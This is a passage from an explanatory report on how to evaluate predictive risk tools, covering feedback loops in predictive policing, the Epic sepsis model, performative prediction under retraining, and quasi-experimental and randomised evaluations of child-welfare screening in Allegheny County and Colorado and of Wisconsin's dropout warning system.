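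One proposed correction needs no access to the software. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. This cancels the effect of the patrols on the records, and in simulations the predictions centred on the true crime rates. The correction works only if officers are equally good at finding crime in both areas.

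PredPol's founders later studied data from Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same with or without the software, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the practice it replaced. But Lum and Isaac note that human analysts often rely on the same police records, so both methods could send officers to the wrong places.

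Feedback also makes it hard to tell whether patrols reduce crime. If extra patrols deter some crimes but police record a larger share of the rest, recorded crime may not fall. Closer supervision can hide a drop in reoffending in the same way.

### Scores that follow the doctor

Staff can also influence the score. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders blood tests and antibiotics. If the tool uses those orders as inputs, its score rises, and it appears to have predicted something the doctor already suspected.

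Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in the Epic sepsis model. Epic sells electronic health record software to a large share of American hospitals. Its sepsis model gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, based partly on data about antibiotics. The researchers examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score within three time windows. The hospital sent alerts at scores of 6 or more.

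| Scores counted | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as patients picked at random. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Staff therefore already suspected most of the cases the model appeared to predict.

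Earlier predictions are also harder to make, because the record contains less information. To see how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, by 0.15, which suggests that it depended more on the orders. But much of that drop probably occurred because less information was available early on.

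The orders are also an imperfect sign of suspicion, since a doctor may order a lactate test for other reasons. Some doctors may have placed an order because of an Epic alert, in which case the tool gets no credit under the strictest window for the treatment that followed. The researchers doubt that alerts affected their results, because an earlier validation at the same hospital excluded patients who were eligible for alerts and found similar performance. The study covers only one hospital, and it measures how accurate the model's predictions were at different times, not whether its alerts saved lives.

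### What retraining does

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of "performative" predictions, meaning predictions that change what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant who seems likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces related ideas to work on economic forecasting in the 1920s.

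Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, which describes how often each combination of traits and outcomes occurs. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on which model is in use. If θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying it, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on data drawn from D(θ).

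Developers often respond to a drop in accuracy by retraining, which means fitting a new model to data that the old one helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the data, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. They call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data produced while it is in use would leave it unchanged. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

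Suppose a hospital's doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk of deterioration is above 30%. The first model predicts a 40% risk for one group of patients, so doctors treat them, and 20% deteriorate. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating the group, and 40% deteriorate. The next retrained model predicts 40% again, and the cycle continues.

Even when retraining settles on a stable model, it can leave patients worse off. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors match the strength of treatment to the score, a stable model might predict a 30% risk, and doctors would then give a milder treatment that leaves the actual risk at 30% instead of 10%.

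Suppose that every 3 points of predicted risk lead to enough treatment to cut the actual risk by 2 points. If a patient's untreated risk is 50% and the model predicts it correctly, treatment lowers the risk to about 17%. Retraining on that outcome lowers the score to 17%, so the patient gets little treatment and the risk rises to 39%. With further rounds of retraining, the risk goes to 24%, then 34%, and eventually settles at 30%. At that point the score matches the outcome exactly, but the patient's risk is nearly twice what it was under the first score, which looked wrong by 33 points. Lighter treatment may be worthwhile if the treatment is expensive or harmful, but the retraining didn't account for either.

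A stable model need not have the lowest error either. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. With a forecast of 83%, heads comes up only 77% of the time, but the average error is lower because the coin is more predictable. A developer who cares only about error could end up with a model that pushes people towards the outcomes it predicts.

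The evidence from medicine comes mostly from simulation. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a study by Vaid and colleagues that used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. In the simulations, a model of death risk lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged) after being used and then retrained once. Using one model could also spoil the data for another, and a new model of death risk lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. The size of these losses depends on how doctors respond to predictions, which the researchers had to simulate.

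Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected. Without that record, a later developer cannot distinguish an untreated low-risk patient from a high-risk patient who was saved by treatment.

Recent papers describe ways to detect feedback while a tool is in use. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that intervenes on a set of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions are changing outcomes. An organisation can repeat the test as conditions change, but it does not show whether the effect on outcomes is good or bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews other methods, including one meant to separate changes caused by the model from changes with outside causes.

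Retraining can also complicate a study of the tool's benefits. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) points out that the outcomes of earlier patients change the model or its threshold, and so affect how doctors treat later patients. A patient with a predicted risk of 12% might get treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Most standard methods assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another's.

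### Estimating the risk without the warning

To judge the invented hospital's tool, an evaluator needs to know how many flagged patients would have deteriorated if nobody had acted on the flags. One way is to model each patient's risk without treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary prediction models do not estimate that risk. A well-known pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. A doctor who sent them home because of their low scores would have put them in danger.

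Setting a model's treatment input to "untreated" can also mislead. PREDICT, a heart-disease model from New Zealand, uses blood-pressure medication as an input. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it estimates a five-year risk of 15%. If a doctor changes only the medication input to "no medication", the estimate falls to 11%. The medication probably isn't raising her risk. Doctors prescribe it to people who already have health problems, and the model leaves some of those problems out.

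van Geloven and colleagues recommend statistical methods that adjust for the reasons doctors chose a treatment. These need records of when patients started and stopped treatment, along with everything important that influenced both the decision and the outcome. As with jailed defendants, the estimates will be wrong if doctors acted on something that nobody recorded.

Another option is silent running, where the hospital calculates and stores the scores but shows them to nobody. The tool cannot affect the outcomes, so the evaluator sees the left-hand column of the hospital's table. No patient loses existing care, so this is an attractive first step before launch. But doctors still give their usual treatments, and their suspicions still feed into scores like Epic's, so the evaluator has to limit the time window as Kamran and colleagues did. Silent running also measures only predictive validity,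 because nobody has acted on an alert.

After launch, the hospital could return to silent mode for a while, computing scores without showing them to clinicians. Chen and colleagues consider a related step, pausing the treatment that the scores trigger. They note that a pause gives an unbiased measure of accuracy but can leave a team dedicated to that treatment without work.

Instead of stopping alerts for everyone, the hospital can withhold them for a small random group. Suppose it has 10,000 patients, flags 1,000 and withholds the alert for 100 of those, chosen at random. About 40% of the 100 deteriorate, compared with 20% of the flagged patients whose doctors got the alert. The hospital can conclude that its tool is accurate and that the alerts work. With the useless tool, both rates would be 20%. If the hospital had only 1,000 patients, it would withhold alerts for just 10 flagged people.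 Four of them might deteriorate, but the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 74%, so the hospital couldn't rule out either explanation.

Withholding alerts raises an ethical objection, because in the larger example about 20 people deteriorate whom an alert would have protected. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues take this objection seriously and illustrate it with a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Women in the unalerted group would still get the best care available without the score, but doctors would target aspirin less accurately, and more of the women would develop the condition.

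They reply that refusing to hold anyone out also harms people. As the population changes, an old score becomes less accurate for everyone, and a score retrained on treated patients can dangerously underestimate risk. Holding out a random group limits the harm to a few people and keeps the score accurate for the rest. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm can be kept from growing faster than the population size to the power of two-thirds. At that rate, a population 1,000 times larger would have about 100 times the total harm, or a tenth as much per person.

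This reply is convincing when risks really do drift and no other method gives a reliable update. It is weaker for a small hospital, which would have to withhold alerts from a larger share of its patients to learn anything. Chen and colleagues offer a way to learn more from each unalerted patient. Pooling the AUCs from treated and untreated patients can favour the wrong model, because treatment most reduces the apparent accuracy of a model that gives high scores to the patients who benefit most. Their method reweights the treated patients to resemble what would have happened without treatment. In tests on simulated and real data, it picked the better model more reliably than an evaluation based on the untreated group alone.

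The ethical objection also depends on the alerts being helpful. If the Epic model's early scores are as uninformative elsewhere as they were in Michigan, patients randomly assigned to go without those alerts would lose very little.

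## Before-and-after comparisons when other things change too

An organisation can withhold alerts at random only if it plans its evaluation before everyone starts using the tool, and most don't. By the time officials ask whether the tool has helped, every judge or caseworker has it, and the only cases handled without it are in old records. Evaluators therefore compare outcomes before and after the launch, as in most of the studies that Viljoen and colleagues reviewed.

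A before-and-after comparison is cheap, and nobody has to go without the tool. But the evaluator has to assume that the old rate would have continued without it. If defendants missed 20% of hearings in the year before the launch and 16% in the year after, the evaluator credits the tool with the fall of 4 percentage points, even though a new bus route to the courthouse could have caused it.

### Subtracting the change elsewhere

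A common remedy, called difference-in-differences, uses places that did not adopt the tool to estimate what would have happened without it. If missed hearings also fell in courts without the tool, for example, that suggests at least some of the fall in courts with the tool would have happened anyway.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts that adopted the tool | 20% | 16% | −4 points |
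| Other courts | 21% | 18% | −3 points |
| Change credited to the tool | | | −1 point |

The other courts improved by 3 percentage points without the tool, so the evaluator assumes that the adopting courts would also have improved by 3 points without it, from 20% to 17%. The adopting courts reached 16%, so the evaluator attributes the remaining point to the tool.

The two groups can start at different rates, but those rates must have been moving in the same direction at the same speed. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. In this example, a small departure from it changes the answer. The tool had no effect if the adopting courts would have improved by 4 points without it, and it did harm if they would have improved by 5.

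Even without the tool, outcomes in courts that adopt one may well have changed differently from outcomes in other courts. An energetic chief judge might introduce a risk tool and text-message reminders in the same year. Or a court might buy the tool because of one unusually bad year, after which its outcomes would have returned to normal anyway. Evaluators can check whether outcomes in the two groups of courts moved together in earlier years. If they did, it is more believable that they would have continued to do so without the tool. But that check can't detect something new that happened only in the adopting courts in the year of the launch.

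The evaluator must also decide whether "parallel" means an equal change in percentage points or an equal proportional change. The other courts' rate fell by 3 points from 21%, a drop of one-seventh. If the adopting courts' rate would also have fallen by one-seventh without the tool, it would have reached 17.1%, and the tool's estimated effect would be 1.1 points. The choice makes little difference here because the two groups started at almost the same rate, but it can decide the result when they start far apart.

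If no other courts are available, an evaluator can extend the adopting courts' own earlier trend, a method called interrupted time series. Suppose missed hearings had already fallen from 24% to 22% to 20% in the three years before the launch. The trend predicts 18% for the next year, so if the actual rate is 16%, the estimated effect of the tool is a 2-point reduction. The same fall from 20% to 16% has now produced estimates of 4, 2 and 1 points, each based on a different assumption about what would have happened without the tool.

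### Reforms that arrive with the tool

Governments often introduce a risk tool as part of a larger reform. Kentucky's 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. The rise was larger for defendants rated low or moderate risk. The tool's influence on judges could explain this difference, but so could the new default.

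By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges "going back to their prior ways". An evaluation that stopped after a few months would have reported a 13-point increase, while one that looked only at early 2016 would have reported less than 6.5. A falling release rate can't by itself confirm Stevenson's explanation, since the rate would also fall if police began arresting people for more serious offences. But the explanation is plausible, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, argue that a tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it.

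A large sample cannot separate the effects of reforms made at the same time. MDRC, an American research organisation, evaluated the PSA in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, with data on more than 60,000 people. If half of them had come before the PSA and half after, and about 20% had missed court, the margin of error on the difference between the two periods would have been only about 0.6 percentage points. But the county changed other bail policies alongside the PSA, so even a precise estimate of their combined effect does not show how much of it came from the PSA.

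### Changes in the people and the records

Dataset shift is a change in the data a tool receives in use, compared with the data developers used to build it. Such a change can make the tool less accurate and a before-and-after comparison unreliable.

Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert in January 2020. In the previous year, 10% of the patients whom the tool would have flagged died. The alert helps, and the death rate among the same kinds of patients falls to 8%. Then COVID-19 patients begin to arrive with fevers and rapid breathing, which the tool treats as signs of sepsis. Soon 30% of flagged patients have COVID-19, and 20% of those with COVID-19 die. The death rate among all flagged patients is now 11.6%, so the alert appears to have done harm.

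The hospital could leave out patients with COVID-19, but the remaining patients may also have changed, because hospitals postponed routine operations and people with milder illnesses stayed at home. It could instead adjust for age, diagnosis and vital signs. This adjustment works only if those variables capture the relevant changes in the patients, and it cannot correct for nurses having less time to respond to alerts.

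### Revisions to the tool

Agencies also revise their tools during evaluations. Suppose the first version has no effect on missed hearings, and a second, introduced halfway through the study, reduces them by 4 percentage points. The evaluator will report an average reduction of 2 points, which is not the effect of either version. Studying each version separately leaves fewer cases for each estimate, and the agency may be using a third version by the time the results are ready. Frequent updates to general-purpose AI models make this problem worse.

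### Allegheny County's tool and what came with it

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people, has had all of these problems with one tool. State law requires the county to investigate reports of child abuse. In most other cases, which mainly concern neglect, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to "screen in" a report for investigation or "screen out" the report. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which uses county records about the people named in the report to predict outcomes such as whether a court will remove a child from home. It converts these predictions into a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores make investigation the default, which a supervisor can override.

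Allegheny County decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, according to its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). It hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the tool independently. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), they compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months because the county initially produced scores only when it already had a record of a child in the report. Many newborns had no record, so the families with scores in those months were not typical.

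Several other things changed between the two periods:

- The county had required a home visit for any family with a child under 7 that it was not already going to investigate. It lowered this age limit to 4 and added other grounds for a visit, such as home schooling.
- Call screeners had mainly collected information for supervisors. They now recommended a decision themselves, although supervisors still had the final word.
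- The number of children in these reports rose from about 1,600 to 1,900 a month, and the share who were Black rose from 47% to 51%.

A later evaluation of a revised version of the tool, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), describes another change from around the same time. Under a new "one caseworker" model, the worker who screened in a report kept the case for investigation.

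The researchers therefore attribute their results to the tool "and associated policies". In one case they could suggest which policy was responsible. Among children whom the county screened out, the share with no further report within 60 days fell slightly, with the largest fall among children aged 4 to 6. That group lost its automatic home visits, so the new visiting rule may have caused the fall.

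### Whether screening became more accurate

In the 2019 evaluation, a decision to screen in a child counted as accurate if the county's investigators then took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose about 4 points, from 42.9% to 46.6%. The interrupted time series instead showed an immediate jump of 10.2 points, with an interval from 7.2 to 13.2.

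The two figures differ because accuracy was falling before the tool arrived and fell again afterwards. The published coefficients imply that accuracy would have been about 41% in December 2016 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the model's estimate of about 51%. By March 2018 it had dropped to about 44%. The earlier trend would have reached 38% by then, so the effect of the tool and its accompanying policies would be 6 points. But if the earlier decline had levelled off at 41% on its own, the effect would be only 3 points. The data cannot show which would have happened, because the interval for the trend just before the launch runs from a fall of 0.47 points a month to a rise of 0.08.

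The choice of baseline also affects claims about the county's workload. The share of children screened in for investigation fell from 48.2% to 46.2%, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that the tool had not increased investigations. But that share had already been declining, and the decline largely stopped when the tool arrived. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that the share might have fallen further without the tool, in which case the tool increased investigations.

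Another aim was to make screeners more consistent. Only 11 screeners had handled at least 350 reports in both periods, and the differences between them did not change significantly. This result is inconclusive rather than evidence of no change, because the researchers say they probably had too little data to detect a change, and the county adds that only a very large one would have been visible.

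In the second phase, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated a rebuilt version of the tool. They used the same baseline period from before the tool and compared it with a later period that ran from late October 2019 to early October 2020. The two periods were about three years apart, and more than half of the later one fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The county had revised the tool repeatedly in the meantime. It launched the rebuilt model in November 2018 and fixed problems over the following weeks. It released another version in July 2019 and widened the criteria for a low-risk label that October. The county also automatically opened a case when an investigation reached its 60th day until March 2019, and afterwards it automatically did not open one. The researchers excluded investigations that lasted this long and adjusted for several of the other changes, but they say these controls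 are imperfect.

Adjustment reversed one of the main results. Among investigated children, the share whom the county accepted for services rose from 36.8% to 38.7%, but after adjustment for risk scores and other characteristics, it fell from 40.0% to 32.0%. The county was now investigating riskier children, with 42% in the tool's highest category, up from 25%. These children are more likely to need services, which pushed up the unadjusted share. But the tool is meant to select riskier children for investigation, so adjusting for the score removes part of the benefit evaluators hope to find. Without adjustment, though, the comparison includes a change the tool did not cause, because the families reported to the county had also become riskier.

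The researchers also looked at abuse reports. The county must investigate all of these, so the tool plays no direct part in the decision. If outcomes changed for abuse reports too, something other than the tool was probably involved.

| Adjusted outcome after investigation | Reports screened with the tool | Abuse reports | Extra fall in points | Proportional falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County accepts the child for services | 40.0% to 32.0% | 20.4% to 16.6% | 4.2 | 20% and 18% |
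| Court removes the child within 180 days | 8.0% to 5.3% | 4.4% to 2.9% | 1.2 | 33% and 33% |

The conclusion depends on whether the changes are compared in percentage points or in proportion. Removals fell by 1.2 percentage points more where the county used the tool, but they fell by a third in both groups, so the tool appears to have had no effect in proportional terms. Even the 1.2-point difference is uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, the published intervals imply a range from about 3 points fewer removals to 0.6 points more. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince themselves warn against subtracting one change from the other, because the policies that accompanied the tool may have affected abuse cases as well.

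The evidence that the tool changed screeners' decisions is much stronger. After adjustment, the chance that the county would investigate a child rose from 56% to 77% in the highest category and fell from 33% to 26% in the lowest. The pandemic could have changed the overall investigation rate, but it is hard to see why it would have raised the rate for high scores and lowered it for low ones. New reports within 180 days also became slightly less common among investigated and screened-out children, though not after abuse reports. This suggests that the county was choosing somewhat better which children to investigate, although the researchers call the improvement modest and its cause partly uncertain.

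*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), a third evaluation, defined a mistake differently. It counted a case as missed if the county screened out a family and a child from that family entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. Investigations that did not lead to foster care also became less common for both groups, whereas they became more common among abuse reports. Abuse reports cannot serve as a comparison for missed cases because the county never screens them out, so the fall in missed cases is a simple before-and-after result.

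### What happened to the racial gap

More than half of the children reported to the county are Black, compared with 13.5% of its population. Critics feared that the tool would increase this disparity. The two Stanford evaluations found that most of the gaps they measured between Black and white children narrowed, but for different reasons.

| Measure | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
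|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: county screens in the child | 53.1% to 50.3% | 43.7% to 42.9% | 9.4 to 7.4 |
| 2019: further action or a new report after screening in | 47.3% to 47.5% | 39.3% to 46.4% | 8.0 to 1.1 |
| 2023, adjusted: county screens in the child | 49.1% to 50.5% | 44.1% to 47.1% | 5.0 to 3.4 |
| 2023, adjusted: county accepts an investigated child for services | 42.7% to 32.1% | 37.1% to 31.7% | 5.6 to 0.4 |
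| 2023, adjusted: court removes an investigated child within 180 days | 8.7% to 5.0% | 7.3% to 5.9% | 1.4 to −0.9 |

In the second row, the gap nearly closed because the rate for white children rose by 7 points while the rate for Black children hardly moved. In the last two rows, rates fell for both groups, but more for Black children. The narrowing in the third row was not statistically significant, with an interval from a 0.2-point widening to a 3.3-point narrowing.

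The unadjusted figures for that third row show the opposite. The county screened in 49% of Black children before the tool and 57% in the later period, while the rate for white children rose only from 42% to 43%. The gap widened from about 7 points to 13. Part of the reason may be a policy change unrelated to the score. The county used to screen out most new reports about families with open cases, but by the later period it usually investigated them. The adjusted analysis accounts for this change, but also for the score itself. A smaller gap among children with the same score will not reassure someone who thinks the tool gives Black families higher scores because the county holds more records on them.

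Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether screening changed differently for Black and white families, so any change that affected both groups equally cancels out. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019 that the county could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child, and afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The reduction was similar, 3.1 points, when they compared families with the same score, so in this period the result does not depend on adjusting for the score. They calculated every family's score with the same later version of the tool to keep the comparison consistent across revisions.

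The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points more, about half of the original gap, in cases where screeners used the tool than in abuse cases. The 95% interval runs from a 3.5-point reduction to a 0.1-point increase, so the result is narrowly inconclusive. Without abuse cases as a comparison group, the estimated reduction was 1.9 points and much more precise, but it is valid only if nothing else changed the gap.

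Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the tool's launch did not coincide with other changes to screening or investigation, but the two Stanford evaluations list several. The new rules on home visits and the new role for screeners applied only to reports that the county could screen out, so comparing removals with those in abuse cases would not remove the influence of these changes. They would distort the estimated effect on the racial gap if they affected Black and white families differently.

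There is still good reason to think the tool contributed. The gap in screening shrank most, by 6 of its original 9 points, among families with the highest scores, for whom the tool makes investigation the default. The rule on home visits, by contrast, depended mainly on children's ages. Across all families, the gap fell sharply when the tool arrived and then rebounded, but among the highest-risk families the reduction lasted.

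Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that screeners' individual racial gaps became more alike. This seems to contradict the 2019 result on consistency, but the two studies measured different things. Rittenhouse and colleagues included 29 screeners, some of whom had handled as few as 20 reports in a period. If half of 20 reports involve Black children, chance alone can easily move a screener's gap by 20 points, so some of the change in how much the gaps varied may reflect how many reports each screener handled.

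### Whether a smaller gap is an improvement

Two of the 2026 study's three authors disclose that they built the tool under contract and still work with the county, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the analysis. But the Stanford evaluations, whose authors did not build the tool, also found narrower gaps on most measures, and the more important disagreements are about what the gaps mean.

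Rittenhouse and colleagues object to research by Cheng and colleagues that compares screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, because the county never intended the tool to act alone. The objection is right if the question is whether adopting the tool changed racial disparities, but it doesn't answer a critic who wants to know whether the scores themselves are fair, or what would happen if the county made them harder to override. At first, the county investigated only 61% of the children for whom the tool made investigation the default.

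People also disagree about whether intervention helps families. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated in 2019 that the county was correctly screening in about 24 more children a month, almost all of them white. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services presented the resulting fall in the racial gap as a benefit, but the size of the fall doesn't show whether it was one. It was a benefit if those children needed help that screeners had previously failed to offer. If investigations and open cases mostly burden families without protecting children, the county narrowed the gap by burdening more white families, and Black families gained little.

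The 2019 accuracy measure can't resolve this, because it counts a screening decision as correct when the agency itself then takes further action. The county argued that investigators' decisions were an independent check because investigators did not see the score. That argument is weaker if, under the "one caseworker" model, the same worker screened in the report and investigated it. But Rittenhouse and colleagues describe screeners and investigators as separate groups in different offices.

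Foster care placement is a more serious outcome than an open case, but officials and a court still decide it. Fewer removals could mean that more children are safe at home, or that the county is missing more abuse. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince note that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either racial group, so a smaller gap in investigations could even coincide with a larger gap in how often the county reaches children who need help. A better test would use harm recorded outside the child-welfare system. For example, a trial in Colorado gave randomly chosen teams of screeners access to a similar score and then measured hospital treatment for injuries.

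## Comparisons at a cut-off and between randomised groups

In Allegheny County, families who were reported after the tool's launch faced different rules from those reported before it, and many of the later families lived through a pandemic. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing two groups over the same period. If a new policy or an outbreak affects both groups equally, its effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's outcome from the other's.

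### Just above and just below the line

Many agencies act on a score only when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a school system estimates each student's chance of graduating and offers help to anyone below 75%. Students at 74.9% and 75.1% are almost identical, but only the first group gets help. If 80% of students just above the line graduate and 84% of those just below it do, the help probably raised their graduation rate by about 4 percentage points. This method, called regression discontinuity, doesn't require withholding help from anyone who would otherwise have received it.

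Few students score very close to 75%, so the evaluator includes some further away, fits a line to the graduation rates on each side of the threshold, and measures the gap between the two lines there. Halving the range of scores included cuts the error from fitting straight lines to curved data to about a quarter, but it also removes about half the students, which makes the confidence interval about 40% wider. The method fails if staff can move a score across the threshold, or if another programme uses the same one.

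Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, applied the cut-off comparison to the state's Dropout Early Warning System. The system predicts each student's chance of graduating on time and assigns a risk level. For most students, a chance below about 75.5% means high risk, one above about 81.5% means low risk, and anything between means moderate risk. The state advises schools to help high-risk students immediately and to look at moderate-risk students afterwards. Schools choose what help to give, such as tutoring or counselling.

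The scores ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 across about 215,000 eighth-graders in four year groups. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The researchers compared students within one percentage point of each threshold to find out whether the labels changed anything.

| Change of label | Students compared | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
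|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The results are inconclusive rather than null, although the first version of the paper reported no evidence that the system had improved graduation rates. The high-risk label could have lowered graduation by as much as 2 points or raised it by almost 12. Even the central estimate of 4.8 points would be a large benefit, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Narrowing the margin of error from 6.8 points to 2 would require about 11.5 times as many students near the threshold, or about 46 years of eighth-graders at the same rate.

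The estimate for the high-risk label also comes from fewer than 1% of the students. It is weak evidence of how the label affects a student with a 30% chance of graduating, who might benefit far more from it or might need more help than a school can give. Every student with that score has the label, so there are no similar students without it to compare them with.

A comparison at the threshold also does not measure the effect of having the system at all. Schools can see the scores as well as the labels. If a school ranks students by score and helps the lowest fifth, students on either side of the high-risk threshold get the same help, and the estimated effect is zero however useful the system is. But if counsellors have a fixed number of hours, they may take time from a student just above the line to help one just below it. The gap between the two would then exaggerate the overall benefit.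 Perdomo and colleagues ran a separate test for effects that the labels might not capture, but it also could not rule out that the predictions had no effect.

The researchers also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They built one model using only school and district data, and another that added data about each student. Of the 11% of students with the lowest predicted chances of graduating, 68% graduated in the first model's group and 61% in the second's. If help raised either group's graduation rate by 5 points, the statewide rate would rise by 0.55 points. This calculation assumes that help works equally well for both groups, and the simpler model would overlook struggling students at successful schools. Still, the comparison shows that even a clear benefit from the labels would not have proved that the state needed a score for every student.

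### Choosing what to randomise

A randomised trial can include people with any score, and the evaluator can assign the tool to cases, workers or whole organisations. In Dane County, the judge saw scores only in even-numbered cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) questions the usual assumption that a score shown in one case does not affect the judge's other decisions. A judge who notices that older defendants usually get low scores may start to release more of them in cases without a score.

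Suppose a judge who has never seen the scores decides wrongly in 30% of cases. After several months with the tool, the judge is wrong in 20% of cases with a score and in 24% of cases without one, having learned from the tool. A trial that randomises this judge's cases will show an improvement of 4 percentage points, although the tool has produced an improvement of 10. Carry-over can also exaggerate a benefit. If the judge instead comes to rely on the scores and is wrong in 33% of cases without them, the trial will show an improvement of 13 points.

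One solution is to randomise the order in which each judge gains or loses the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) treats a decision-maker's cases as a sequence and allows earlier scores to affect later decisions. In one of the sequences it defines, the judge sees scores up to a certain case and none afterwards. In the example, comparing judges who have lost the scores with judges who never had them would reveal the 6 points that came from learning. The other 4 points come from seeing the score for the current case. The method assumes that judges learn only from their own cases, which is less plausible if they discuss the tool with each other.

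Randomising larger units reduces carry-over but leaves the evaluator with fewer of them.

| What the evaluator randomises | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | There are many, and the same worker handles both kinds | Workers carry lessons from one case to another |
| Families | A family stays in one group if someone reports it again | The same workers still handle both groups |
| Teams on a given day | Everyone at a meeting has the same information | Families and workers can switch groups on another day |
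| Judges or caseworkers | Nobody alternates between having the tool and not having it | There may be few of them, and they differ and talk to each other |
| Clinics or schools | Close colleagues all work in the same way | Local differences can resemble an effect of the tool |
| Districts | The trial includes changes to the whole service | There are very few |

With four districts, there are six ways to choose the two that get the tool. Even if the tool does nothing, there is a one-in-six chance that the two districts with the best outcomes will both have it. With eight districts, the chance that the best four will all have it is one in 70. It is easier to recruit many schools than many districts, and Perdomo and colleagues describe trials of dropout warning systems that randomised 73 and 41 schools.

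### A trial with families in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised families in a large Colorado county. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county's tool, like Allegheny's, used past records to score each child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The tool did not use the new allegation or recommend a decision.

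After hearing the allegation, a team member looked up the family in the tool. For families in one group, the screen showed every child's score and emphasised the highest. For the other group, it showed no scores. Teams were free to ignore the tool, but their notes mention the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

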